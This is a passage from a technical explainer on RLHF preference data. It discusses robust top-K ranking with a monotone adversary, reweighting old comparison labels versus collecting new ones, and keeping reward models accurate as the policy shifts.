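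On an open platform, someone might add comparisons to influence the ranking, even if raters label every one of them honestly. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this problem where the goal is to identify the best K of n items. The data begin with randomly chosen pairs. An adversary sees these pairs and can add any others, but can't influence which item wins a comparison.

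If the Bradley-Terry model holds and every compared pair has many labels, extra honest comparisons can't make the ordinary fit less precise, because adding a comparison never increases the resistance between two items in the resistance calculation. When labels are limited, however, it is hard to prove that every item's score is accurate. The standard proofs assume that the compared pairs are random and evenly spread, which the adversary can easily prevent. For sparse data, an earlier guarantee for arbitrary sets of pairs requires up to n times as many comparisons as necessary.

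Yang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting. Their algorithm gives each compared pair a weight between 0 and 1, limits the total weight on any item, and maximises the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted graph Laplacian. The algorithm doesn't use the outcomes of the comparisons, so the weighting is label-independent, and its running time is almost proportional to the number of compared pairs. The number of comparisons needed is then on the order of

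n log n / (gap between the Kth and the next item)²

which is the best possible rate for purely random pairs, except that large gaps may require an extra factor of up to log² n.

It is unclear whether the weights are necessary. Yang and colleagues prove that the ordinary fit has the same error rate in one uneven case, where items belong to clusters and are compared more often within clusters than between them. Their simulation doesn't settle the question, because it compares the weighted fit on all the data with an ordinary fit on the random pairs alone, not with an ordinary fit on all the data.

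The stronger argument for weighting is that the model may be misspecified, a case their theorem excludes. In the example with a, b and c, someone could put a first just by adding enough honest comparisons of a with b, and weighting the pairs equally would remove this effect. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, equal weights only waste information, so the refitting check is worth running before adopting them.

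### Weighting old labels or buying new ones

Weighting only requires refitting the model, so it is worth trying whenever the dataset has a reasonable number of pairs of each important kind. When one kind is scarce, a few new labels of that kind can help far more. In the best-of-eight example, the 10,000 labels are worth about 1,700 after weighting. Another 1,000 labels from the same recipe would raise this to about 1,900. If the developer instead collected those 1,000 labels on pairs of top-band responses and recalculated the weights, all 11,000 labels would be worth about 6,600. Active selection can help choose which pairs to label within the band.

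New labels are also the only remedy when the data contain no pairs of a certain kind, or when the choice of pairs depended on the labels and nobody recorded the rule. If the refit reverses very few target pairs and accuracy in every important band is close to the limit set by rater agreement, neither weighting nor collecting more labels is worthwhile.

Reinforcement learning quickly makes old labels less useful. Suppose raters compared random pairs of the starting policy's responses, and the developer weights those pairs to match the current policy. If the current policy writes each response as often as best-of-4 sampling from the starting policy would select it, 1,000 old pairs are about as useful as 190 new ones. For best-of-16 they are about as useful as 15 new pairs, and for best-of-64 about one.

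Ackermann and colleagues chose weighting because they considered new labels costly and slow. On a two-dimensional test problem with a very small reward model, weighting worked without any flattening of the weights. The policy came close to the optimum after three rounds of training, while standard training stalled. For language models, they had to compromise by raising the weights to the power of 0.001 and capping them. With that exponent alone, a pair that has become e^100 times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of 0.9, so the weights are nearly equal.

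Their gains on language models were still large. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two retrainings of the reward model. But each round also changed the KL penalty, measuring it from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with a single random seed, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training and 67.5% when only the penalty changed. Adding the weighted reward model raised it to 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The change of penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement, which weakens the evidence that the original mix of pairs caused standard training's lower win rate.

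Weighting by policy also requires the probability that the original policy gave to each response. Developers who might use this method later should save those probabilities when they collect the data, because they can't recover them for responses from people or closed models.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes an alternative called DIAL, which takes a reward model trained on older pairs and keeps adapting it to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, this sped up training and improved results on a separate test set. DIAL needs no new labels, but without them it can't detect that raters dislike something the policy has only just started doing.

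Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's outputs can correct distortion from the choice of pairs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the usual solution and discusses how often to do it. If the developer collects labels after every small change to the policy, much of the information in each batch is wasted. If the developer waits too long, the policy can move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. A reasonable schedule is to test the reward model on fresh pairs of the policy's own responses at regular checkpoints, and to collect a new batch of labels whenever its accuracy drops clearly below the limit set by rater agreement.

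Fresh labels can still miss the reward model's errors, because the reward model shapes the policy that generates the next batch of pairs. If the reward model scores one style too highly, the policy may soon produce only that style, and raters will never see the alternatives that would expose the error. Each new batch should therefore include some responses from earlier policies or other models, paired with the current policy's responses to the same prompts.
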